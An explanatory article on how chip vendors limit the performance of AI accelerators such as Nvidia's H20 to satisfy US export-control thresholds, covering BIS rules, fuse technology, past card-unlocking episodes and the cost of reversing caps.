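# How chip vendors limit the performance of AI accelerators to meet export rules

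## What a compliant chip has to stay under

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for selling the fastest AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, sets the limits in operations per second and gigabytes per second. Vendors have mostly kept their Chinese customers by selling slower versions of chips they already make. Nvidia, the US company that dominates the market, has done this several times, and the slower chip is often the same silicon with part of it switched off.

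A performance cap is a deliberate limit that keeps a chip below what its silicon could do. The factory can burn a cap permanently into the chip, or the vendor can write it into software and remove it in a later version. Who could undo a cap after the sale, what that would cost, and whether an outsider would notice all depend on which part of the chip the cap acts on. The vendor chooses that part based on which numerical limit in the rule the chip has to stay under.

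### The parts a cap can act on

An accelerator is a chip for doing the arithmetic of AI models quickly, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit). At its centre is the die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Much of an Nvidia die consists of one processor block repeated over and over, the streaming multiprocessor (SM), and a large die holds more than a hundred of them. Each SM contains a few tensor cores, units that multiply matrices. AI models consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so tensor cores supply most of a GPU's AI performance. The clock sets how many times a second they work. Peak speed is then a plain product:

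operations per second = SMs × tensor cores per SM × operations per tensor core per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

Take away half the SMs, or halve the clock, and the result halves.

The other parts move data. Memory channels connect the die to the memory chips (DRAM) beside it. Their combined rate, called memory bandwidth, limits how fast the tensor cores get numbers to multiply. This matters most when a trained model is producing text, because the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory for each new word or part of a word. Chip-to-chip links connect accelerators to each other and matter most in training, when thousands of chips work on a single model and keep exchanging results. Slowing the memory or the links leaves the tensor cores idle for longer but doesn't change their rated speed.

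Lowering a chip's power limit is a less effective way to meet the rules, because BIS measures a chip's theoretical peak performance rather than the speed it can sustain. Every accelerator has a power limit in watts and reduces its clock speed when it gets close to that limit, so a lower limit slows heavy work. But it doesn't help the chip comply unless it also lowers the theoretical peak.

### How BIS measures speed

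The measure is total processing performance (TPP). The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation, D = A × B + C, consists of a multiplication and an addition. Datasheets conventionally count it as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, uses the highest total.

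Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. Tensor cores commonly perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the product is the same. In an example from BIS, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU with no performance cap, performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. That is 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,800. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in a matrix. The rule counts only the dense figure.

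BIS assumes that a chip's peak rate equals the highest value the manufacturer claims in its own literature, so anyone with a datasheet can calculate its TPP. But a datasheet describes the product on sale. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a bare die may have a higher TPP than the finished chip, because manufacturers often reduce performance during testing and packaging. The difference is latent capability, which is performance that is physically present in a sold chip but switched off.

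Vendors also cannot get under the limit by splitting the work among several small chips on one board. CSET explains that the calculation applies at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board, so the chips on it count together.

The companion measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that factories typically use at 16 nanometres and below. It includes on-die caches but not separate memory stacks. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 19.4. CSET treats performance density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since newer designs perform more operations per square millimetre.

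The density formula counts the whole die, including any silicon the vendor has switched off. Disabling most of a large die lowers its TPP but not its area, so its density falls too. A small die that reaches the same TPP with nothing switched off has a much higher density and may fail the test. The formula therefore has the awkward side effect of favouring the compliant chip with the most latent capability.

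### The ceilings in date order

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first ceiling. A chip needed a licence for China if its links carried, or could be programmed to carry, at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions, and its performance also reached 4,800 on a scale nearly identical to TPP. A vendor could therefore avoid this licence requirement by staying under either limit. Nvidia designed its chips for China to stay under the link limit. CSET reports that BIS came to believe such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

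So in October 2023 BIS rewrote the test around TPP and performance density. These are the bands for exports to China in that version:

| TPP | Performance density | Chip for data centres | Any other chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | full licence | advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | full licence | free |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | advance notice to BIS | free |
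| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | advance notice to BIS | free |
| all other combinations | | free | free |

"Advance notice" refers to the licence exception Notified Advanced Computing. For shipments to China, the exporter must apply to BIS at least 25 days ahead, a process CSET describes as an expedited licence. "Free" means that this control doesn't apply, though another still can if the buyer is on a US blacklist.

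The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test from entry 3A090, the item on the control list that covers advanced chips. The entry contains TPP, performance density and a data-centre test, but no transfer rate, so a chip going to China can no longer avoid 3A090 by having slower links. Summaries of the rule disagree on whether the test survived. The confusion may well come from a neighbouring entry, 3A991.p, which does include a link speed of 150 GB/s. That entry covers much weaker chips and requires a licence only on anti-terrorism grounds, which concern countries such as Iran and North Korea.

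Its replacement was far more demanding. To sell the H100's die in China under the 2023 bands, a vendor must give up about 70% of its arithmetic performance just to get below a TPP of 4,800. Even then the density is about 5.9, which puts the chip in a band that requires notice to BIS. Between 2,400 and 4,800, a data-centre chip escapes control only if its density is below 1.6, which takes at least 1,500 square millimetres of logic, nearly twice the area of the H100's die. The practical target is therefore a TPP just under 2,400, about 15% of what the die can do, and Nvidia's H20, designed for China, meets it.

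The 2023 bands also had a gap, because they put no limit on memory or links. An H20 with a small fraction of the H100's arithmetic speed could still have the very fast memory needed to run a model for users. In April 2025 the US government closed the gap with a letter telling Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Entry 3A090 did not change, so a chip could now meet every published limit and still need a licence. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the administration assured Nvidia three months later that H20 shipments could resume.

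The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced two larger thresholds in January 2026, a TPP of 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, which determine how BIS reviews licence applications. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more still needs a licence. If the chip is below both new thresholds, BIS weighs the application on its merits, and otherwise it presumes a denial. The policy sets no threshold for link bandwidth, though applicants must report it along with memory capacity and peak power. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 uses the same die as the H100 with faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800, well below the 21,000 threshold.

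To use this route, exporters must show that the sale will not make US customers wait longer or divert factory capacity from them. An independent US laboratory must test a sample of the goods. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and shipments of it to China may not exceed half of the vendor's shipments to US customers. A vendor therefore cannot reduce a faster chip to a TPP of 20,900 for the Chinese market and apply under this policy, because a version made only for China has no US customers and its shipment limit would be zero. Applicants must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, which makes it harder to change an existing product quietly.

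BIS's newest rule, issued in November 2026, covers renting chips rather than shipping them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the US law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence for chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That total is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The note lists no changes to the ceilings for a single chip.

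### Chips that are not for data centres

The right-hand column of the table is based on a note to entry 3A090. The entry does not apply to a chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. A non-datacenter chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is subject only to the lighter controls. Performance density does not matter in either case.

The same die can face very different rules on a data-centre card and a gaming card. For example, a 600-square-millimetre die with a TPP of 4,700 has a density of about 7.8. It needs a full licence for China on a data-centre card, but neither a licence nor the expedited procedure on a gaming card. Gaming cards therefore only have to stay under a TPP limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which CSET uses as its example of a gaming card, exceeded that limit and so needed the expedited procedure.

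According to CSET, BIS wanted to avoid restricting chips that would be hard to use in data centres for training large models. To identify these chips, officials and lawyers look for features that only a data centre needs, such as a socket for fast links, and at how the vendor describes the product in press releases and datasheets. Outsiders can check the physical features. Marketing is weaker evidence because it doesn't restrict how buyers use the chip. A gaming card's tensor cores do the same arithmetic in a server as in a desktop PC, and the card is less useful in a large cluster mostly because it lacks fast links.

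### Four ways to get under the line

A vendor can switch off SMs on a full die, usually with fuses, which can be set only once. It can leave the arithmetic units alone and cut chip-to-chip links or memory channels. It can put the limit in firmware, the software stored on the card that starts and manages the chip, or in the driver, the vendor's software on the host computer that lets programs use the chip. It can also order a different die, which need not contain any disabled capability. That requires a new tape-out, in which the finished design is released to the factory, and the factory then makes a new set of masks.

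The most sensible way to limit a chip has changed with the rules. In 2022 a vendor could comply by reducing the bandwidth of the links between chips. That doesn't help under the 2023 performance bands, so a vendor of data-centre chips has reason to remove arithmetic units from a large die instead. Since the April 2025 letter, vendors have had to consider bandwidth again.

### Sales to China at the end of 2026

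The largest recent sales involved no performance cap. The H200s that went to China under the January 2026 policy were ordinary H200s. The trade was restrained by a licence and by a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States from the factory in Taiwan.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes House committee records of approvals for that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, with the entries marked as not shipped. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, said a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Deliveries were held up partly by Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on US technology. It approved the first deliveries, to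 ByteDance and Tencent, only in August and case by case. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter to 25 October. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by then, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong,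 pending Beijing's approval to import them. By early December there was no sign that shipments would resume.

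## How fuses make a limit permanent

Chipmakers used fuses long before they had export rules to meet. A large die often has a fault, and a fuse lets the factory disable the faulty block and still sell the chip. A vendor that caps a chip for China can use the same fuses to disable working blocks.

### From wafer to finished chip

A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of the H100's. Before cutting up the wafer, the factory touches fine probes to each die's contacts, powers the die and runs test patterns. This step, called wafer probe, shows which blocks fail, how fast the transistors switch and how much current they leak when idle.

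Some test results are stored in the chip's fuses. Switchbrew's *Fuses*, a page on a hobbyist wiki about the Nintendo Switch, lists the fuse fields in the console's Nvidia Tegra processor. They include speed and leakage measurements, a grade from wafer probe and another from final test. Other fields hold the production lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. Nvidia's Linux code *fuse tegra30* reads these fields, so software on a finished Tegra product can trace the chip to its original position on a specific wafer.

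The factory then sorts the dies by their faults and speed. Beyond3D's *NV40 Pipeline Overview* describes the die in Nvidia's GeForce 6800, which had 16 pixel pipelines (the processor blocks of the time) in groups of four. The die was so large that most copies may well have had faults. If one pipeline was bad, Nvidia could disable its group and sell the die as a 12-pipeline product. Disabling smaller groups wastes less silicon, and SemiAccurate criticised Nvidia's later Fermi GPUs because the company could only fuse off large blocks. Partly disabled dies are still normal. AleksandarK's *NVIDIA GB202 "Blackwell" Die Exposed, Shows the Massive 24,576 CUDA Core Configuration* reports that the die in the RTX 5090 gaming card has 128 megabytes of cache, of which 96 are switched on.

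Faults explain only some of the disabled blocks. Every card of a given model has to perform the same, so the factory disables as many blocks on a flawless die as on one with several faults. For a heavily capped export chip, the factory may disable dozens of SMs on a die with only one or two faulty ones, so nearly all of the disabled SMs are functional.

The factory can program the fuses before or after packaging, depending on their type. Laser fuses must be cut while the die is bare. Electrical fuses can also be programmed in a finished package, even in the field, according to IEEE's *eFuse*. But an industry blog on Design And Reuse (2015) said that most designs at the time still allowed programming only on the wafer. Nvidia seems to program fuses at more than one stage. Its Tegra processor has several disable fuses for the same group of GPU processors, and their names suggest successive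 rounds of probing. This would let Nvidia disable a block after a later test even if the block had passed an earlier one.

The timing of fusing matters commercially because a vendor can't turn a fused chip back into a faster model when demand or the rules change. In *Secure reconfiguration of hardware device operating features*, a patent assigned to Nvidia, Gupta, Speiser and colleagues (2020) write that a drawback of fuses is that the vendor has to predict early in production how many chips of each model it will sell.

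Packaging attaches the die to a base that has the contacts for the circuit board. In most data-centre GPUs, it also places memory stacks beside the die. In final test, the factory runs the packaged chip and checks that its remaining blocks work together at the speed of the model it will be sold as.

### What changes inside a fuse

The oldest common type of fuse is a thin metal link that a laser evaporates. Neighbouring links can't be much closer together than the laser's wavelength, typically about a micrometre, which limits how small the fuses can be. According to IBM's *Product specific sub micron e fuse reliability and design qualification*, laser fuses also need empty space around them, in case the beam is slightly off target, and usually a cavity to catch the debris.

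*Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides* (Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer, 2002) describes the electrical fuse that largely replaced the earlier kind. The fuse is a strip of polysilicon about 1.2 micrometres long, with a cobalt silicide coating that carries most of the current. To program it, a transistor on the chip sends about 10 milliamps through the strip for 200 microseconds. The strip heats to roughly 850°C, and the flow of electrons pushes cobalt atoms from the negative end towards the positive end. This movement of atoms, called electromigration, raises the strip's resistance from about 120 ohms to millions of ohms. Chip designers normally try to prevent electromigration because it destroys wires.

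The researchers confirmed the mechanism by reversing the current, which moved the cobalt-free patch to the other end of the strip. A stronger pulse tore the strip in the middle. They preferred the weaker pulse because other ways of raising the resistance, such as rupture by heat, gave inconsistent results that could change as the chip warmed and cooled. The high final resistance also helps keep the setting permanent, because reading the fuse sends too little current through it to push the atoms back.

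Newer factories had to make fuses from a different material. Design And Reuse's *A Look at Metal eFuses* explains that chips with metal transistor gates no longer have the polysilicon layer that served as the fuse, and describes metal replacements from Intel and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Intel was using its version by about 2009. Today's accelerators also have metal gates, so their fuses are probably metal, and the measurements from 2002 are only a rough guide to them.

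Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts as an insulator, usually a very thin layer of oxide between two conductors. A high voltage then creates a conducting path through it.

None of these changes can be reversed. Nvidia states in a guide for developers of car computers that a blown fuse "cannot be unblown again", though the same guide describes software that customers can use to blow more fuses. Software can't blow the fuses that block outdated firmware, and Nvidia blows those on its own production line.

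### From a fuse to a switched-off block

A fuse of this kind stores one bit and does not carry the current that powers an SM. When the chip starts, a small circuit measures each fuse's resistance and copies the result into a register, a few bits of fast memory that the rest of the chip can read. Switchbrew describes a bank of these registers in the Tegra processor, called the fuse cache.

The register can then disable a block in several ways. It can hold open a switch in the block's power supply, so the block gets no current. It can stop the clock signal, which leaves the block powered but idle. Or it can remove the block from the chip's internal addressing, so the hardware that hands out work skips it. Designers can combine these methods. Nvidia does not appear to have published which ones it uses for the SMs in its data-centre GPUs.

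Some evidence comes from people who write open-source drivers. *PFUSE*, part of envytools' reverse-engineered manual for Nvidia GPUs, lists a "TPC disable mask" for the generations that began with the G80 die in 2006. A TPC is a small group of SMs, and a mask is a row of bits, typically one per TPC. A second mask covers partitions, the blocks that connect the die to memory. According to envytools, software cannot override these factory settings.

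There is less public evidence for newer chips. The Linux kernel's *regs.rs*, part of an open driver for Nvidia GPUs, defines a fuse status bit that shows whether the display unit is disabled on the GA100, the die in the A100 accelerator. So software can read at least one fused setting on a recent data-centre die. It would be natural for Nvidia to handle SMs in a similar way, but this is an inference, because the entry doesn't cover them.

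Hardware or firmware can mark a block as disabled without actually disabling it. An older open-source driver for Nvidia GPUs in the Linux kernel skips any block marked as disabled, but the user can tell the driver to ignore the mark. The block may then start to work if the mark was only an instruction to the driver, but not if the block has no power or clock.

### Why the reading logic matters as much as the fuse

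The limit set by a blown fuse can therefore fail even though the fuse itself is permanent. The limit holds only if every step between the fuse and the block enforces it, and chip engineers deliberately build exceptions into those steps so they can test a setting before burning it and find faults in chips that customers return.

The Tegra processor has a bypass mode for its fuses, which Switchbrew documents as available only while another fuse, "production_mode", is unburnt. Burning that fuse before sale disables the bypass. The bypass would still work on an engineering sample that left the factory with "production_mode" unburnt, even if all its other fuses were set correctly.

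A vendor can also make a fused setting reversible. *Method and apparatus to control access to device enable features* (Miranda, House and Bachand, 2013), a patent assigned to the chipmaker AMD, describes a processor with a second bank of fuses. The vendor unlocks the chip with a secret number and programs the second bank. The chip then uses those values instead of the first bank's, or combines the two. In one version it combines them with an exclusive-or, a logic operation in which two ones make a zero, so burning a second fuse reverses the setting although the first fuse stays burned.

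The inventors made the lock just strong enough that breaking it would cost more than the extra performance was worth. In their example, an attacker can try one number every millisecond, so the secret must be 37 bits long for guessing to take more than 18 months per chip on average. An accelerator with most of its performance disabled would need a stronger lock, because unlocking it could be worth tens of thousands of dollars per chip. Strengthening the lock is easy, since each extra bit doubles the guessing time. The design can also block further attempts after a number of wrong guesses, and a final fuse can prevent any future change.

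In the Nvidia patent, Gupta and colleagues describe a way to override fuse settings without new fuses. The GPU reads its default settings from the fuses at power-on, but a security processor on the chip can load different settings if they carry a valid signature. If the signature check fails, the GPU keeps the defaults. The override is lost whenever the chip loses power, so the security processor must reload it at each start. The patent doesn't prove that Nvidia sells GPUs with this feature, but it does show that setting a limit with fuses doesn't necessarily stop the vendor from changing it later.

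### When buyers could turn units back on

Buyers of some older consumer chips could override the limit themselves. ATI's Radeon 9500, a graphics card launched in 2002, used a die with eight pipelines, but ATI enabled only four. The limit depended on an identification number that marked the card as the cheaper model. At first, owners changed the number on the circuit board or in the card's firmware. Later, a modified driver was enough, according to Neowin's *Turn your Radeon 9500 into 9700 using software*.

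The conversion did not always work, because some of the disabled pipelines were faulty. Readers commenting on Slashdot's *How to change your Radeon 9500 into a 9700 256* suspected such pipelines when a converted card drew checkerboard patterns on the screen. Some boards also lacked parts that the faster model had. According to a post in the *Radeon 9500 mod thread* on the AnandTech forums, certain versions had copper traces for only a 128-bit memory connection, and software could not add the missing ones.

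Nvidia's GeForce 6800 line had both fixed and writable limits, because Nvidia locked the disabled units in hardware on some cards and in software on others. The tuning program RivaTuner could restore only the software-locked units, as TweakPC's *RivaTuner 2.0 Release Candidate 15.1* explains. Even then, success was uncertain, and Guru3D's *GeForce 6800 GS 256 MB (AGP)* (2005) compared the attempt to playing a slot machine, because Nvidia had usually disabled the units for a defect.

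On dies after the Radeon 9500's generation, meanwhile, ATI set the number of pipelines with a laser cut instead of a resistor, according to TechPowerUp's *X800/X850 Pro VIVO to XT PE Bios Mod*. One version of the X800 Pro lacked the cut, and its owners could enable the extra pipelines through the firmware. On another card, the X800 GTO², firmware was the only lock, and TechPowerUp's *X800 GTO and GTO² to X850 XT Mod* had found no card with defective pipelines. ATI had switched off working silicon purely to create a cheaper model. An export cap similarly leaves working silicon switched off, so the kind of lock matters much more than it does for a faulty part.

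Processors had the same problem. AMD's Phenom II X2 and X3, which went on sale in 2009, were mostly four-core dies with one or two cores disabled. On many motherboards, a firmware option for adjusting clocks re-enabled the disabled cores, and some of them worked perfectly. The motherboard's firmware could evidently override AMD's setting, however AMD had recorded it.

Vendors have since closed most of these routes. Electrical fuses made a hardware lock cheap, because the factory no longer had to use a laser on each die and usually got the fuse design free from its process supplier. From the Maxwell generation of 2014, Nvidia also added a security processor that stops a GPU from starting with unauthorised firmware, according to TechPowerUp. The change was uneven across the industry, and as late as 2016 owners of some AMD Radeon RX 460 cards restored disabled processors by installing different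 firmware.

### What physical reversal would cost

Reversing a fuse itself would require rebuilding a conducting link inside a finished chip or, for an antifuse, breaking one. Laboratories have reconnected blown fuses on some older and simpler chips. No one is publicly known to have restored the fused-off SMs of a modern data-centre GPU, so the cost of doing that can only be estimated.

The likely tool is a focused ion beam, which chip companies use to rewire prototypes. A suitable machine costs about a million dollars or more, and laboratories rent out time on one for hundreds of dollars an hour. The operator would have to be a specialist and know exactly where the fuses are, which vendors keep secret. The package would also be hard to open without damage, because the die in a large accelerator typically lies face down on a silicon base, with memory stacks packed closely around it.

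The number of repairs matters even more. Suppose a cap disables 50 SMs in pairs, with one stored bit per pair. That makes 25 bits. Miranda and colleagues describe storing each bit in three fuses and taking a majority vote, to guard against a fuse that fails. If an accelerator did the same, an attacker would have to repair two of every three, or 50 fuses in total. The chance that all of them succeed is:

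chance of a working chip = (chance that one repair succeeds)^50

If each chip needs 50 repairs and 99% of repairs succeed, about 61% of the chips survive, compared with about 8% if 95% succeed. At two hours per repair and $400 an hour, repairing one chip costs $40,000. With the 99% success rate, that comes to about $66,000 per working chip, not including the price of the ruined chips. Buying a smuggled H100 would probably be cheaper. All of these inputs are guesses, but the real cost would have to be far lower than this estimate for the work to pay off in bulk.

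An attacker might avoid most of that work by altering the logic that reads the fuses instead of the fuses themselves. If one change could affect every disabled SM, the cost per chip might fall to a few thousand dollars, but nobody outside the vendor can say whether a given accelerator could be altered this way. Each chip would still need individual treatment, and at ten hours apiece, 10,000 chips would take a single machine more than 11 years of continuous work. A well-funded laboratory could perhaps restore a few chips for study, but not enough to fill a data centre. The restored SMs might also include faulty ones, and the vendor's signed firmware might not accept the new configuration.

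A leaked vendor key would be a much greater danger, because it could undo a cap without any physical work. The number of chips it could unlock would depend on the design of the lock. AMD's inventors proposed a different random number for every processor, so one leaked number would unlock only one chip. In the Nvidia patent, an authorisation can apply to one chip or to a whole class of them.

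## Switching off processors on a full die

Nvidia's H20 is the main example of a data-centre chip that meets the rules by reducing arithmetic performance. Nvidia designed it after BIS rewrote the test in October 2023. It uses the H100's die with nearly half of the SMs switched off, and fuses presumably keep them off permanently. Most of the reduction comes from a separate limit on how fast the remaining SMs multiply matrices, although the disabled SMs are the best-known part of the design.

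### Where the H20 sits under the 2023 limits

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported the H20's specifications in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, about a month before mass production. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans* later reproduced a full table from a retailer's listing. The table gives 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 296 trillion at 8 bits, 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, links of 900 GB/s and a power limit of 400 watts.

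Nvidia does not appear to have published a datasheet for the H20. A forum user who asked the company for one was only told to contact the sales team (12150073, *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*). But *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes running H20s at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, a large customer, lists the same figures of 148 and 296 trillion operations per second.

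The chip's position under the 2023 rule follows from two short calculations:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The 8-bit figure gives the same TPP. Both results, and the per-SM figures and cost estimates that follow, are new calculations from the published specifications, not figures from Nvidia.

The H20's TPP is just 32 below the 2,400 limit, and its density is under the 3.2 limit that applies there, so the 2023 bands did not cover it. On a die this size, a density of 3.2 would allow a TPP of about 2,600, so the 2,400 limit is what constrains the H20. The large die still matters, because at the same TPP a die of 740 square millimetres or less would fail the density test.

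Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, says in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that this is the usual pattern, in which the government sets limits and new chips appear just below them.

### Fewer SMs explain only part of the cut

Nvidia has never disclosed how many SMs the H20 has, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The usual figure of 78 comes from an entry in the database of Geekbench, a benchmark program. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* reports that the full die has 144 SMs, of which the fastest version of the H100 uses 132.

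If nothing else had changed, the H20's speed would have fallen in proportion to its SMs. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 78 of its SMs would perform:

989 × 78 ÷ 132 = 584 trillion

That would give the H20 a TPP of about 9,350, almost four times the limit it has to meet. The published speed is only about a quarter of 584 trillion, so something must also be slowing the tensor cores in each SM. The same comparison for other kinds of arithmetic, using Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, shows how selective the cut is:

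| Trillions of operations per second | H100, 132 SMs | Expected from 78 SMs | H20 as published | Published ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 989 | 584 | 148 | 25% |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,979 | 1,169 | 296 | 25% |
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 67 | 40 | 44 | 111% |
| 64-bit, ordinary cores | 34 | 20 | 1 | 5% |

Nvidia probably cut the number of tensor operations each H20 SM performs per cycle to exactly a quarter of the H100's and left the clock almost unchanged. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) notes that the H100's tensor cores can have a lower maximum clock than the rest of the SM, which runs at up to 1,980 megahertz (MHz). At 16 bits their clock is 1,830 MHz, and each SM performs 4,096 operations per cycle. If an H20 SM performs 1,024, 78 of them need a clock of about 1,850 MHz to reach 148 trillion operations per second, which is within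 about 1% of the H100's tensor clock. Nvidia still has to limit the clock, because above about 1,880 MHz the 78 SMs would have a TPP of more than 2,400.

The speed of double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic fell much further. Some of that cut was probably necessary. The H100's tensor cores do 64-bit arithmetic at 67 trillion operations per second, so 78 SMs at the same rate per SM would reach about 40 trillion. Multiplying by 64 gives a TPP of about 2,530, which is over the limit. But the published speed of 1 trillion gives a TPP of only 64, so Nvidia cut far more than the rule required. AI customers lose little, because their models hardly use 64-bit numbers, but scientific simulations often depend on them.

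The published 32-bit figure, by contrast, is higher than the SM count implies. Each SM has 128 ordinary cores that perform two 32-bit operations per cycle, so 78 SMs at 1,980 MHz should reach about 39.5 trillion operations per second. Reaching the published 44 trillion would take a clock of about 2,200 MHz or about 87 SMs. The specifications circulated before the chip went on sale, so Nvidia may have changed the number of SMs late. Alternatively, the H20 may run at a higher clock than the H100. Nobody has confirmed either explanation. The mismatch doesn't affect compliance, since 44 × 32 is only 1,408. Missing SMs still wouldn't explain the cut in tensor performance, because 87 SMs at the full tensor rate would exceed the published 148 trillion by even more than 78 would.

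The Geekbench result also suggests that the ordinary cores kept their speed. Mujtaba gives the H20's score as 248,992 and the 132-SM H100's as 352,212, so the H20 reached 71% of the H100's score with 59% as many SMs. This test mostly exercises the ordinary cores and the memory, so its score reflects little of the cap. A program limited by matrix multiplication would lose about 85% of its speed.

### How Nvidia might limit the tensor cores

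Nvidia has not disclosed how it limits the tensor rate. It could have fused off three of the four tensor cores in each SM. It could also have left all four working and used a fuse or a firmware setting to let each start an operation only one cycle in four.

Tencent Technology speculated that the H20 might have a new layout because it would leave too much silicon unused to make disabling individual points on the H100's die worthwhile, though it called the evidence inconclusive. A new layout seems unlikely because the H20's 60 megabytes of cache and six memory stacks match the full H100 die, while the H100 itself uses only five stacks. Nvidia also couldn't have saved much silicon without failing the density test.

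How the tensor limit is enforced matters because it lowers the H20's performance more than the disabled SMs do. Restoring the chip to 132 SMs with the tensor limit still in place would give it a TPP of about 4,000, while removing only the tensor limit would give it roughly 9,400. If that limit is a fuse, a buyer would face the same physical obstacles as with the disabled SMs. If it is in firmware, anyone able to sign firmware for the chip could nearly quadruple its speed without altering the silicon. No one is publicly known to have done so.

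### Why 78 slow SMs are better than 20 fast ones

Each SM in an H100 contributes about 120 to its TPP, so 20 of them come to just under 2,400. Nvidia could have matched the H20's TPP by leaving 20 SMs at full speed and switching off the other 124, but the product would have been much worse.

Besides tensor cores, an SM contains ordinary cores, registers and a block of fast local memory, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). A language model needs the ordinary cores for the steps between matrix multiplications, such as rescaling numbers and calculating exponentials. Twenty SMs would offer about 10 trillion 32-bit operations per second, a quarter of what 78 can do. They would also have about 5 megabytes of local memory in total, compared with about 20 megabytes for 78 SMs.

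The SMs also have to fetch the data. If each can take in 64 bytes per clock cycle, a typical rate for recent Nvidia GPUs, 20 SMs could take in about 2,300 GB/s. The H20's memory supplies 4,000 GB/s, so more than 40% of its bandwidth would go unused. 78 SMs could take in about 9,100 GB/s, well above what the memory can deliver.

Software for the H20 takes advantage of its large number of SMs. LMSYS's *HPC-Ops × SGLang* (2026) describes a library that the Chinese company Tencent uses to run its models. When a model generates text, many of its multiplications are small and limited by memory, which leaves SMs underused. The library cuts the work into small pieces and spreads them evenly across the SMs. The most uneven test used a batch of one very long conversation and 31 short ones. There, the library ran the attention step, in which the model processes earlier text, 2.95 times faster than a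 fixed division of the work did.

*Think Before You Grid-Search* shows when the slow tensor cores matter. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) compares a chip's arithmetic speed with its memory bandwidth:

ridge point = peak operations per second ÷ bytes read from memory per second

For 8-bit arithmetic, the H20's ridge point is 296 ÷ 4.0, or 74 operations per byte, and the H100's is about 590. A task that needs fewer operations per byte than the ridge point is limited by memory bandwidth, so faster tensor cores wouldn't speed it up. Producing text usually needs fewer than 74, so the H20 does it about as fast as its memory allows. Reading a long prompt needs far more than 74, so the H20's reduced arithmetic capacity slows it down. The same limit slows training, which multiplies large matrices.

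Patel and colleagues calculated before the launch that the H20 would run language models over 20% faster than the H100, despite having 15% of its arithmetic throughput. That speedup is close to the H20's 19% advantage in memory bandwidth.

Measurements on real models show the same effect when the H20 is compared with a much newer chip. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports that a server with eight H20s produced up to 271 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for a single request, compared with 383.7 for Nvidia's B300. The B300 was therefore 1.42 times as fast, although it has about 45.6 times the H20's peak tensor speed in the formats used and 1.67 times its memory bandwidth. These H20s were a later version with 141 gigabytes of memory, and the engineers had tuned the software heavily. A single request is also the H20's best case, because it leaves most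 of the B300's arithmetic units idle.

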